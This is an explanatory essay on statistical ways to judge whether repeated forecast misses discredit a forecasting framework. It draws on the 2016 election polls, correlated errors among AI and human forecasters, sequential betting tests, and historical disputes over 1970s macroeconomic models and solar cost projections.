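Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election after forecasters using much the same polls had all expected Hillary Clinton to beat him. Their confidence varied widely. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance, other models tracked by the *New York Times* gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and the Princeton Election Consortium gave him about 1%.

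The forecasters saw the race in much the same way. Drew Linzer, whose model gave Trump a 12% chance, wrote in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that every model based on polls had the same best guess and "was wrong in the same way". He argued that FiveThirtyEight simply trusted the polls less, which widened its range in both directions. The polls had Clinton ahead by five points in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and by seven in Michigan, and she lost all three. Across all the states, Trump's margin beat the polls by an average of five points.

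Wang and FiveThirtyEight had very similar margins for Clinton, but differed mainly in how much error common to all the polls they allowed for. In December 2016 Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had put this error at less than one percentage point on the eve of the vote, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. He had set the number in July, when "it seemed like a minor parameter".

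The forecasts depended heavily on the assumed size of the shared error. Suppose Clinton leads by two points in the states that will decide the election, and the shared error follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is 4 points, Trump wins 31% of the time. If it is 0.9 points, he wins about 1% of the time. These results are close to the two published forecasts, even though the lead is the same and only the disputed standard deviation changes. Earlier in the campaign, Wang had used 3 points, which would have given Trump about a 25% chance, but he had built the model so that the standard deviation shrank as the election approached.

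*The Devil in the Polling Data*, in Nautilus, gives another example of this fragility, with one forecaster 70% sure of a Clinton win and another 99% sure. If both learn that the polls overstate her by four points, the first should drop to 47% and the second to 37%.

The link between states also affects how to judge FiveThirtyEight, which gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Chance's *Epic Fail?* calls it unfair to multiply these into a one-in-125 chance of Trump winning all three, because FiveThirtyEight explicitly assumed that the outcomes were correlated, and because anyone can make a forecaster look bad by picking out its weakest forecasts afterwards. If the three states had been perfectly linked, the chance would have been 16.5%, or about one in six. The probability implied by FiveThirtyEight's assumption was somewhere in between. FiveThirtyEight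 had warned of correlated polling errors before the vote, as Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math* points out.

FiveThirtyEight could reasonably call the miss bad luck, but Wang could not, and he didn't. In the comments under Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, he attributed his failure to a four-point error across all polls, "amplified by my excessively aggressive estimate of systematic error". That estimate was a parameter of his model, and it was the part that failed. Both forecasters shared the core claim that polls taken just before an election show roughly how people will vote, and an average miss of five points does not refute it.

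### Why one election isn't enough to measure ρ

The 2016 result is good evidence that Wang's standard deviation of 0.9 points for the shared error was too small, but it doesn't establish that FiveThirtyEight's figure of 4 was right. A shared error of four points is about 2,700 times as probable under a standard deviation of 4 as under 0.9, but it is almost equally probable under standard deviations of 3 and 5. The shared error takes only one value in a single period, however many polls or forecasts there are, and one value is weak evidence of how widely such values usually range.

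The scatter among one year's forecasts doesn't show whether the framework is wrong, either. Suppose ten errors average 1.5 stated standard deviations, with a spread of 0.5 around that average. Two explanations fit these errors equally well. If the stated spreads were right and ρ is 0.75, the miss is only 1.7 standard errors. If the private errors are half the stated size and there is normally no shared error, the miss is 9.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence against the framework.

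It takes many periods to show how often forecasts miss together, and elections provide them. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what the usual stated margins of error imply. Margins meant to contain the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of presidential polls. Across all the races, the errors centred on zero and favoured neither party, but polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average.

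Those figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. For Senate races the typical error was 3.7 points, and the shared error averaged 2.1 points in size. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.6, so ρ, the shared fraction of the variance, is 2.6²/3.7², or about half. However many polls one Senate race has, together they carry no more information than about two independent polls. The average of twenty would typically be off by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 if their errors were independent.

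"Twice the stated margin" describes these polls and isn't a general rule. A reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, objected that a larger sample shrinks the stated margin without shrinking the bias, so the ratio must vary, and one of the study's authors agreed. The method should carry over to other fields, which would measure the shared error over many past rounds and include it in the stated range. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend this to pollsters, and suggest using historical averages because the bias in any particular election is hard to estimate.

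AI forecasters don't have a record as large as the 608 elections. With eight independent periods, the standard error of the shared variance estimate is about half the estimate, and a yearly series that started in 2021 has only about five periods. The correlation between errors may also change while people are measuring it. Dudley and Eisenberg's *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States between 2020 and 2022. One model's errors were positively correlated with a second model's and negatively correlated with a third's, although the second and third were strongly correlated with each other. This happened because each pair of models overlapped in a different stretch of the pandemic.

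### Grouping forecasts by what drives them

Without a long record, a forecaster can still group forecasts that would fail for the same reason. Scores on ten reasoning exams probably depend on the same training methods, chip shipments depend on factories and export rules, and the share of hospitals using AI depends on budgets and regulators. Suppose there are three such groups of five forecasts, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The fifteen forecasts provide as much evidence as about 2.9 independent ones. If all fifteen were exam scores, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, they would provide as much as 1.2.

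Grouping also helps locate the fault. Misses only among the exam forecasts suggest that a side assumption is wrong, while misses in all three groups suggest that the core claim is. Forecasters should write down the groups beforehand, because anyone can redraw them after the event to isolate the failures.

People's guesses about which forecasts belong together can be wrong, so it helps to check them against the errors. Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of about 0.60 among the COVID-19 models. When they sorted the models into four clusters by how their errors varied together, the average correlation within clusters was 0.91. They attribute the correlation to a narrow range of methods and to nearly all the models relying on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. After the 2016 election, Linzer tried a different check by rerunning his model without any polls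 from the two largest contributors to his data, which had supplied 29% of all polls. The forecast barely changed, so those two firms did not cause the error.

An average correlation can hide a group of forecasts that fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of AI models that judge which of two answers is better. They found that when a few judges fail together on the same items, the average correlation can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable. The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it is a poor substitute for knowing which forecasts fail together.

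### Forecasters who read the same things

Forecasters' errors are often correlated because the forecasters share information. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analysed this case for experts. Suppose two forecasters each average the estimates in ten equally good reports, and both use six of the same reports. Their errors will correlate at 0.6, even if they have never met and both reason well.

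Consulting the same AI model can have a similar effect, even while it improves every individual forecast. Suppose 100 people have independent errors with a variance of 1. Each asks the same AI model, whose own error is independent of theirs and just as large, and moves halfway to its answer. The variance of each person's error falls from 1 to 0.5. But everyone's error now contains half of the AI model's, so the correlation between any two people's errors rises from 0 to 0.5. The variance of the group's average error rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, so 100 misses from this group carry about as much evidence as two independent misses.

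Using different AI models adds little independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. For people, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. Some of the correlation between the models would exist even if they had no flaws in common, because all forecasts of an event are compared with the same outcome. Two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 30% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens.

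Models also share mistakes on questions with settled answers, which avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues put the correlation among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

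A forecaster that differs from the rest is therefore worth more to a group than its own record suggests. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of AI models on 113 questions about real events. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but leaving it out worsened the best combination the most, because its forecasts were the least similar to the others. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference.

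It is uncertain whether AI models have already made human forecasters more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* follows 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the AI models' answers, but this shift is explained by both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that AI models had no effect. In financial markets, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research in which trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the launch, as we would expect if traders relied on the same models. Forecasters could make the question easier to answer by recording which AI model they consulted for each forecast, so that readers could group those who used the same one.

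## Tests for misses that repeat over time

Repeated misses by the same forecasters can reveal a fault that many simultaneous misses cannot, because each year brings new surprises that affect all the forecasts. Ten forecasts for one year may provide little more evidence than one, but one forecast a year for ten years provides as much as ten independent forecasts if each year's surprises are unrelated to the next year's.

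Forecast errors are not independent when the forecast periods overlap. Suppose a group forecasts every January what the best AI system will score on a test three years later. The forecasts from 2020 and 2021 both cover 2021 and 2022, so a discovery in either year throws off both. If each year's surprises are independent and equally large, the errors of forecasts made one year apart have a correlation of 2/3, and those made two years apart 1/3. Ten such forecasts provide about as much evidence as 3.7 independent ones. With a five-year horizon the figure is 2.4, so ten misses in a row in the same direction may come from two or three surprises.

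### Bias, common shock and noise

The economists Antony Davies and Kajal Lahiri (1995) split each error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, into three parts:

error of forecaster i in year t = bias of i + common shock in t + private noise of i in t

The bias is a forecaster's lasting tendency to guess too low or too high. The common shock is whatever surprised everyone that year, and the noise is the rest. Davies and Lahiri also allowed for forecasts of the same year made at different times. The common shock to a forecast made 18 months ahead includes every surprise that affects one made 12 months ahead, plus those from the six months between.

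In this invented example, three people forecast a test score in four separate years. Positive errors mean the forecast was too low.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 16 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Forecaster B | 11 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| Forecaster C | 9 | −2 | −6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 12 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Common shock | 8 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

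Each year's common shock is that year's average error minus the overall average of 4. A's error of 16 in year 1 is therefore the sum of a bias of 7, a shock of 8 and noise of 1.

The group guessed 4 points too low on average. The table contains only four common shocks, one per year, and the standard error calculated from the four yearly averages is 3.2. That puts the group an unremarkable 1.3 standard errors from zero. Treating the 12 errors as independent would give a standard error of 1.8, which would put the group 2.2 standard errors from zero and make it look biased.

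The split assumes that the shocks average zero over the four years. If they averaged 4 instead, the biases would be 3, 0 and −3, and the errors in the table would be the same. A fault that all the forecasters share therefore looks like a run of bad luck until enough years have passed. Differences between forecasters show up much sooner, because subtracting one forecaster's errors from another's removes the common shock. A's errors exceeded C's by 7, 4, 7 and 6 points, an average of 6 with a standard error of 0.7. Four years are enough to show that A guesses lower than C, but not that the group guesses too low.

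### Forecasters who only looked irrational

Economists call a forecast rational if its errors average zero and nobody could have predicted them from what the forecaster knew at the time. Most early studies concluded that price forecasters failed this standard. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, found that professional forecasters met it. One reason for the different result was that their tests allowed for errors correlated across forecasters. When prices jump unexpectedly, everyone misses together, and a test that treats each miss as independent exaggerates the evidence, as with the 12 errors in the table.

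Keane and Runkle give three other reasons why their result differs from those of earlier studies, so it doesn't show that common shocks alone had misled those studies. They compared forecasts with the first published figures rather than later revisions, tested individual forecasts rather than averages, and studied professionals, who have a financial incentive to report what they really expect.

Averaging forecasts can make rational forecasters look irrational. Suppose a quantity is the mean of two independent numbers, each zero on average, and two forecasters each know a different one. If the numbers are 8 and 4, the best forecasts are 4 and 2, which average 3, while the outcome is 6. The average forecast is always half the outcome, although neither forecaster could have done better. So when a survey's average forecast of AI progress is repeatedly too cautious, the individuals may still be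 using what they know well. The mistake would be to treat the average as one well-informed person's forecast.

Keane and Runkle reached a similar conclusion about company profits in *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998). Analysts passed the test once it allowed for correlated errors among firms in similar industries and for asset write-downs, which lower reported profits but which analysts deliberately leave out of their forecasts. The write-downs are a case of a badly matched question, because analysts were forecasting profit before write-downs and the test used profit after them.

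A pattern of errors can change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* compares revisions to inflation forecasts with the errors that followed. Over the whole record, forecasters who raised their forecasts still tended to be too low, which suggests they adjust too slowly. But the strength of this relationship changed significantly across three periods, beginning with the 1970s. A correction based on the whole record might therefore have made forecasts worse in some periods. Before blaming a framework for a repeated error, it helps to split the record and check that the error appears in each part.

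### Comparing two forecasters

The econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed what became the standard comparison in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each date t, one subtracts the second forecaster's penalty from the first's. The penalty can be the Brier score, the squared error or almost any other measure of how bad a miss is. If the forecasters are equally good, these differences, dₜ, average zero in the long run. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

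DM = d̄ / √(V/T), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

T is the number of dates, and h is how many periods ahead the forecasts reach. γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ₁ is their covariance with the differences one period later. When T is large, a DM above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level. In *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the calculation as essentially a robust t-statistic, one whose standard error allows for dependence.

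Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is worse than another's by an average of 0.06 over 25 dates, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.03 and DM is 2.0. If the forecasts are made three periods ahead and the differences correlate at 0.5 one period apart and 0.25 two periods apart, V is 2.5 times as large, which raises the standard error to 0.047 and lowers DM to 1.3. Two equally good forecasters would produce a DM at least that far from zero about 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for a DM of 2.0.

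The formula accounts for dependence between dates, but not between questions on the same date. If one training method lets AI pass ten tests, the more optimistic forecaster wins on all ten at once. The safest approach is to average the ten differences into one number for that date, so that T is the number of dates.

The method also assumes that the differences behave in roughly the same way throughout the record. Choe and Ramdas point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) that the person running the test often cannot check this assumption. It is a poor fit for AI, where the pace of change is in dispute. The estimate of V is also very rough with only five or six yearly outcomes.

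### A running bet against a forecaster

Ordinary significance tests assume a number of outcomes fixed in advance. If someone instead checks a forecaster's record after each outcome and stops once it looks bad, the tests will find poor performance too often. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. An ordinary t-test at the 5% level should find a difference between them 5% of the time. When the user also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the test found one 12% of the time.

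One way to test for repeated misses is to bet against the forecaster. A gambler starts with a pot of 1 and stakes it on question after question. If the forecaster's claim is true, the bets are fair or worse for the gambler, so the pot should not grow on average. Statisticians call the pot an e-value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If six out of 100 gamblers who each started with 1 reached 20 and stopped, they would hold 120, more than all 100 started with, and fair bets can't produce that on average. Someone can therefore check the pot after every question, stop at any time and treat a pot of 20 as evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

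Suppose the forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing each test in a series, and the gambler thinks 50% is closer. Betting at the forecaster's odds, each pass multiplies the pot by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each failure by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Each multiplier is the likelihood ratio for that test. Two passes multiply the pot by 25, which is enough to reject the 10% forecasts.

A milder claim is that the forecaster scores at least as well, on average, as a rival who forecasts 50%. Under the Brier score, this is true if the real chance of a pass is at most 30%, halfway between the two forecasts. Each pass then multiplies the pot by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If AI passes two tests, fails the third and passes five more, the pot is 1.7, 2.8, 2.0, 3.3, 5.5, 9.2, 15.3 and 25.5 after each test in turn, which is enough to reject the claim after the eighth.

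Being able to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. With no failures, the gambler needs six passes to reach 20. Someone who decided beforehand to look at three tests would need only three passes, because the chance of passing all three is at most 0.3³, or 2.7%. The gambler must also fix each bet before the outcome, because a bet chosen afterwards can always win.

Suppose the ten tests in a year all depend on one discovery. The gambler can't multiply the ten results as if they were separate bets, but can split the stake evenly among them, which is valid however closely the tests are linked. At the forecaster's own odds, the pot grows to 5 if AI passes all ten. If the group again gives ten new tests a 10% chance each the next year, and AI again passes them all, the pot reaches 25. It therefore passes 20 only after the second year of misses.

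Henzi and Ziegel test whether a forecaster is at least as good as the rival on every question, given what was known at the time. Rejecting that claim shows only that the rival was better on some questions. Choe and Ramdas test which forecaster is better on average, which is usually more useful. They compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. The odds did better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. With a few dozen questions about AI, only large differences between forecasters will show.

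One forecaster's calibration can be checked as outcomes arrive, without comparing the forecaster to a rival. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents such a test and applies it to weather forecasts. If a forecaster's distributions are calibrated, one outcome in ten should land in the top tenth of the distribution forecast for it. A gambler who suspects that the forecasts are too low can keep betting that more will land there.

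#### Outcomes that arrive late

Multiplying the pot requires each result to arrive before the next bet. A group that makes three-year forecasts every January makes its 2021 forecast before it knows the outcome of its 2020 forecast. The gambler therefore needs three pots, one for 2020, 2023 and 2026, another for 2021, 2024 and 2027, and a third for 2022, 2025 and 2028. Henzi and Ziegel average the three pots. They also raise the threshold for stopping, because some bets are always pending and may lose. In the comparison with the rival, a losing bet multiplies its pot by 0.71, so the average must reach 20/0.71, or about 28.

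A pot's guarantee can also fail if someone stops because of information from outside that pot. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), Choe and Ramdas simulated a test for patterns in random data, using an observer who stopped on seeing five zeros in a row. The average pot was 1.39, but a valid pot can average at most 1. They correct this by shrinking each pot's highest value so far before averaging the pots. One valid adjustment is to take half the square root, which turns a pot of 100 into 5. Long-range forecasts are thus hard to test. A group that forecasts five years ahead needs five pots, each of which gets one new result every five years.

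### Sound theories that forecast badly

Hendry and his colleague Michael Clements argued in the 1990s that the theory behind the forecasts may be sound even if a forecaster fails all these tests. Hendry explains in *Seeing into the Future* that models built on true causes beat models without them in a stationary world, where averages and relationships stay the same. After a location shift, models built on true causes may no longer forecast better.

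In the earlier example of a location shift, the average jumped from 40 to 60, and half of any gap between the value and the average remained a year later. The table compares a forecaster who has the right theory of this movement but hasn't noticed the new average with a naive forecaster who repeats the last value. It leaves out chance variation.

| Year after the shift | Outcome | Forecast from the theory | Naive forecast |
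|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 58.75 | 48.75 | 57.5 |

The naive forecast's error halves each year, while the theory's never shrinks. Had the average stayed at 40, the naive forecast's expected squared error would have been a third larger than the theory's. Hendry and Mizon (2012) apply this reasoning to the financial crisis, which almost none of the large models at central banks and government agencies forecast. They argue that understanding an economy is essential for policy advice but not necessarily for accurate forecasts.

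A forecaster can often repair the forecasts without giving up the theory. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* proposes combining the causal knowledge in a model with the robustness of naive methods. One simple way is to add last year's error to this year's forecast. In the table, this removes the miss from year 2 onwards. In stable periods it would double the expected squared error, because it would add last year's chance variation to this year's.

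But a framework that never foresees shifts is itself flawed. Economic agencies usually publish a forecast with a story about why it will come true. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, accept that a failed forecast "need not impugn" the model, but conclude that the failure almost always discredits the story and the policy built on it. A group that said AI progress would slow because training data were running out has to give up that explanation if progress speeds up, even if it can keep its equations.

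A framework can also be wrong about how often shifts happen. Suppose forecasters state ranges that make sense only if a large shift happens about once in 50 years, and three occur in ten years. If shifts did happen once in 50 years, the chance of three or more in that time was less than one in a thousand. If they happened once every five years, it was about 32%. Nobody could have been expected to predict when each shift would come, but the forecasters could have stated wider ranges. Likewise, forecasters of AI trends can reasonably excuse one miss by citing an unforeseen break, but if they use that excuse a third time, they have been wrong about how often breaks occur.

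### Re-running a model with the true inputs

If forecasters used an explicit model, they can rerun it with the actual input values. If the miss disappears, the inputs were wrong; otherwise the model's structure, meaning how it turns inputs into an outcome, was wrong.

The earlier model of test scores, which adds 10 points to a score of 24 for each tenfold rise in effective computing power, forecast 40 from ten times the hardware and four times the efficiency. Suppose the score turns out to be 55. If hardware actually rose 100-fold and efficiency tenfold, re-running the model with those values gives 54, so the inputs explain 14 of the 15 points in the miss. If hardware and efficiency rose as assumed, the model still gives 40, and the whole miss comes from the model's structure or from chance. A mixed result is more likely in practice. With ten times the hardware and 25 times the efficiency,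 the model gives 48, so the inputs explain 8 points of the miss and leave 7 unexplained.

One accurate re-run is weak support for the model's structure, because two errors may cancel. Re-running the model for each of several years with the same equations is a better test.

The main weakness of the method is that some inputs may come from the framework itself. Suppose its supporters had argued that AI would earn too little to pay for many more chips. If companies then buy ten times more chips than predicted, re-running the model with the real number attributes the miss to a bad input rather than the equations, even though the supporters were wrong about earnings. That belief might even be the framework's core claim. An independent forecaster who had taken the chip numbers from an industry report, and said so, could fairly blame the report. Because the judgment depends on what each had claimed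 beforehand, forecasters should list which inputs their framework explains and which they borrow.

An input can also depend on the outcome. Fast progress attracts investment, which pays for more chips, so researchers who re-run the model with the actual number of chips attribute to the inputs growth that the model should perhaps have predicted. The problem is worse if they infer efficiency from the test scores, because they would then choose whatever efficiency fits the score of 55, and the miss would disappear even if the model's structure was wrong.

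Many AI forecasts come from judgement, so there is no model to rerun with the actual inputs. Forecasters can instead publish conditional forecasts in advance, such as a median score of 40 if effective computing power rises fortyfold and 54 if it rises a thousandfold. After the outcome, others can look up the forecast for the inputs that occurred, and the forecasters can't change their account of what they would have predicted.

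## Three historical disputes over a failing framework

Economists, energy modellers and AI researchers have each spent years arguing about whether a run of missed forecasts meant a framework was wrong. In all three disputes, the defenders blamed something other than the framework's core claim, and enough time has passed to compare their explanations with later events.

### Keynesian models and the inflation of the 1970s

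In the 1960s, American economists forecast the economy with large statistical models that drew on the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In these models, total spending drove output and employment over a few years because wages and prices adjusted slowly, so a government could reduce unemployment by spending more or cutting taxes. The models also contained a Phillips curve, a trade-off in which lower unemployment comes with higher inflation.

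The curve fitted American data from the 1950s and 1960s fairly well, but in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were often high together, a combination known as stagflation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston held a conference on the problem in June 1978, where Lucas and Sargent presented the harshest paper, *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*. The models of the late 1960s had implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4% if it accepted 4% inflation. If so, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have produced the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s. Instead, average unemployment was the highest since the 1930s, which Lucas and Sargent called "econometric failure on a grand scale".

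They put much of the blame on how the models treated expectations. In a simplified version with invented numbers, unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls to 4%, and a model fitted to those years shows a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had published this argument in 1967 and 1968, before the trade-off broke down, so it passes Lakatos's test of predicting something new.

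Lucas and Sargent thought changing a few equations would be futile. They wanted models in which people make the best use of their information and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. In such models, only unexpected changes in the money supply affect output, so a central bank cannot keep unemployment low by any regular policy. They admitted that nobody had yet built a model of this kind as detailed as the leading Keynesian ones.

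#### The shocks the models left out

The Keynesians replied that their models lacked supply shocks, events that raise prices and reduce output at the same time. Harvests had failed, and the price of imported oil had quadrupled. The economist Robert Solow said in *Summary and Evaluation*, his closing remarks to the conference, that his colleagues had studied spending in great detail and neglected supply. He gave the standard models a B or a B minus.

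The Princeton economist Alan Blinder worked out this defence in a 1982 chapter. He argued that food and energy shocks set off both of the decade's bursts of inflation, in 1973–75 and 1978–80. The end of President Nixon's price controls added to the first. Consumer price inflation rose by about eight percentage points between 1977 and early 1980, but Blinder estimated that the underlying rate might have risen by as little as three, with special factors (mainly food, energy and mortgage rates) causing the rest. By that estimate, someone who had expected no shocks would have missed most of the rise, though Blinder was estimating inflation and not any forecaster's errors.

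The repair also had to explain the unemployment. Blinder and Rudd argue in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited* (2008) that expensive oil reduced spending as well as supply, and that the lost spending did more harm. Their repair therefore uses the core Keynesian claim to explain the recessions.

The explanation also implies a particular pattern of inflation. In Blinder and Rudd's simulation, energy prices jump by 35% and stay there. Overall inflation rises by about six percentage points and falls back within months, while inflation without food and energy rises later and by much less. Both bursts of the 1970s followed roughly this pattern, and Blinder and Rudd stress that a good explanation must account for the falls in inflation as well as the rises. This match is weaker support than it looks, because they estimated the model on data from 1961 to 1984, which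 include both bursts.

#### What the numbers showed in 1978

Stephen McNees presented the forecasting records at the same conference in *An Empirical Assessment of "New Theories" of Inflation and Unemployment*. One price equation, by the economist Robert Gordon, had a typical error of 1.0 percentage point on the data he had fitted it to, which ended in 1971. Over 1971–76 its typical error was 2.4. The squared error was nearly six times as large, and a ratio of about two would have been enough to reject the equation. After Gordon refitted it to data through 1976, the error fell back to about 1.0. This was weak evidence for the equation, because the original had also fitted its own period well. The original equation's forecasts had also been too high, while professional forecasters' largest errors on inflation came from forecasts that were too low.

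McNees also reported how modellers' current models performed when re-run with the true inputs. The consulting firm DRI's real-time forecasts of inflation over the year ahead had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 for its re-run model. Four of the five re-run models beat the original forecasts, which suggests that unexpected inputs caused much of the miss. But the modellers had revised their equations after seeing the 1970s, and any model looks better when tested on the years it was fitted to. A simple statistical model with no outside inputs had a typical error of 2.1 on the years McNees fitted it to and 2.9 on new ones.

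Sargent's rival equation, which predicts unemployment only from its own past, did no better. One quarter ahead, it was about as accurate as three commercial forecasting services, with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. Six quarters ahead, its error was 1.8 points, against 1.1 to 1.4 for the services. The services could adjust their forecasts by judgement, so the comparison reflected more than the theories. When McNees compared the equation with a Keynesian model without such adjustments, the difference in accuracy was too small to decide between them.

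So an observer in 1978 could have known that the models of 1970–71 had failed, that no one had tested the repaired versions on new data, that the rival had not yet produced better forecasts, and that there were two faults. Friedman and Phelps's argument accounted for 1970 and 1972, years for which others had to invoke special factors, but its early versions couldn't easily explain 1973–75, when food and oil prices jumped. Solow warned that "you can almost always patch up a model after the fact", and said the test was whether the repaired models would hold up through the next decade's surprises.

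#### The next decades

In a 1992 review, McNees found that the largest errors in one leading forecaster's inflation forecasts were sustained underestimates in 1973–75 and 1978–80, followed by large overestimates in 1983. From then until early 1992, no year-ahead forecast missed inflation by more than 2¼ points. This only weakly supports the repaired models, because inflation had also become much steadier and easier to forecast. When oil prices rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, forecasts for that year made before the invasion were 2.1 points too low.

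The repaired models, which include supply shocks, can account for the late 1990s, when inflation and unemployment were both low. They did less well after 2002. By mid-2008, consumer energy prices had risen by about 57% relative to other prices, compared with 22% after the first oil shock of the 1970s and 42% after the second. Yet inflation and output hardly reacted. The later rise was slower, and after seeing the result, Blinder and Rudd made a second repair by pointing to changes in the economy that may have weakened the effect of oil.

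Economists still disagree about how much to blame supply shocks and how much to blame the Federal Reserve. Aurélien Goutsmedt, a historian of economics, found that explanations published between 1975 and 1986 stressed supply shocks, while those from 1997 to 2013 stressed the Federal Reserve's mistakes. Blinder and Rudd, in *Oil shocks redux*, describe a rival account by Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian in which loose monetary policy raised the price of oil itself. If that is right, the shocks were not independent inputs, and re-running a model with the true oil price attributes too much of its error to bad luck. Economists had the same argument about demand and supply over the inflation surge of 2021–2023.

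Opinions also differ on why the Keynesian models lost ground. Blinder (1988), in *The Fall and Rise of Keynesian Economics*, argues that the rival theory gained support because it was intellectually appealing, not because it explained events better. Leeson (1994), in *The Rise and Fall and Fall of Keynesian Economics?*, replies that Blinder had not proved his claim that the Phillips curve still held. Paul Romer, in *Solow's Choice*, thinks Lucas and Sargent were right that the large models had a fatal flaw, but wrong to think their own models were ready to guide policy.

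The rival's central proposition, that predictable policy cannot affect output, also failed. Goutsmedt (2017) reports in *Stagflation and the crossroad in macroeconomics* that Gordon dated its collapse to a conference session in October 1978, only four months after the Boston meeting. Gordon was an opponent, so his date is partisan. Academic economists turned away from the large models, but central banks and other institutions kept using them.

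The two sides disagreed about what the core claim was. Lucas and Sargent called the trade-off between inflation and output a key element of all Keynesian models, so they took its failure as the failure of the whole framework. Many Keynesians had already accepted that no permanent trade-off exists, but still held that spending affects output in the short run. The evidence supports dropping the permanent trade-off but does not come close to refuting the claim about spending, so anyone who treated the two as a single belief would have been wrong to keep both or to reject both.

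### Solar power that kept getting cheaper

Climate policy relies on models that link energy and the economy. Given a climate target, they calculate the cheapest mix of technologies, so the core claim behind them is that costs, policies and physical limits determine which technologies people adopt. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

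These differences compound. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, and more than $54 in every one of the 2,905 projections. At the actual rate it cost $20.

The nine teams shared assumptions, so if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their projections would carry only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent forecasts. The misses also went in the same direction for years, which is stronger evidence of a wrong framework. Projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also overestimated solar costs and underestimated deployment, and the agency has repeatedly raised its outlook for solar.

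#### Floors and speed limits

Many of the models already contained Wright's law, a rule under which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20 and production grows by 44% a year, as solar electricity did on average for 30 years, the cost falls by about 11% a year. This is close to the long-run rate for solar power, which was about 10%.

Modellers then added floor costs, below which the price of a technology could never fall, and deployment limits, which capped how fast people could install it. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and solar prices repeatedly fell below them. Both limits push projections towards expensive solar power and slow installation, which explains why the forecasts missed in the same direction.

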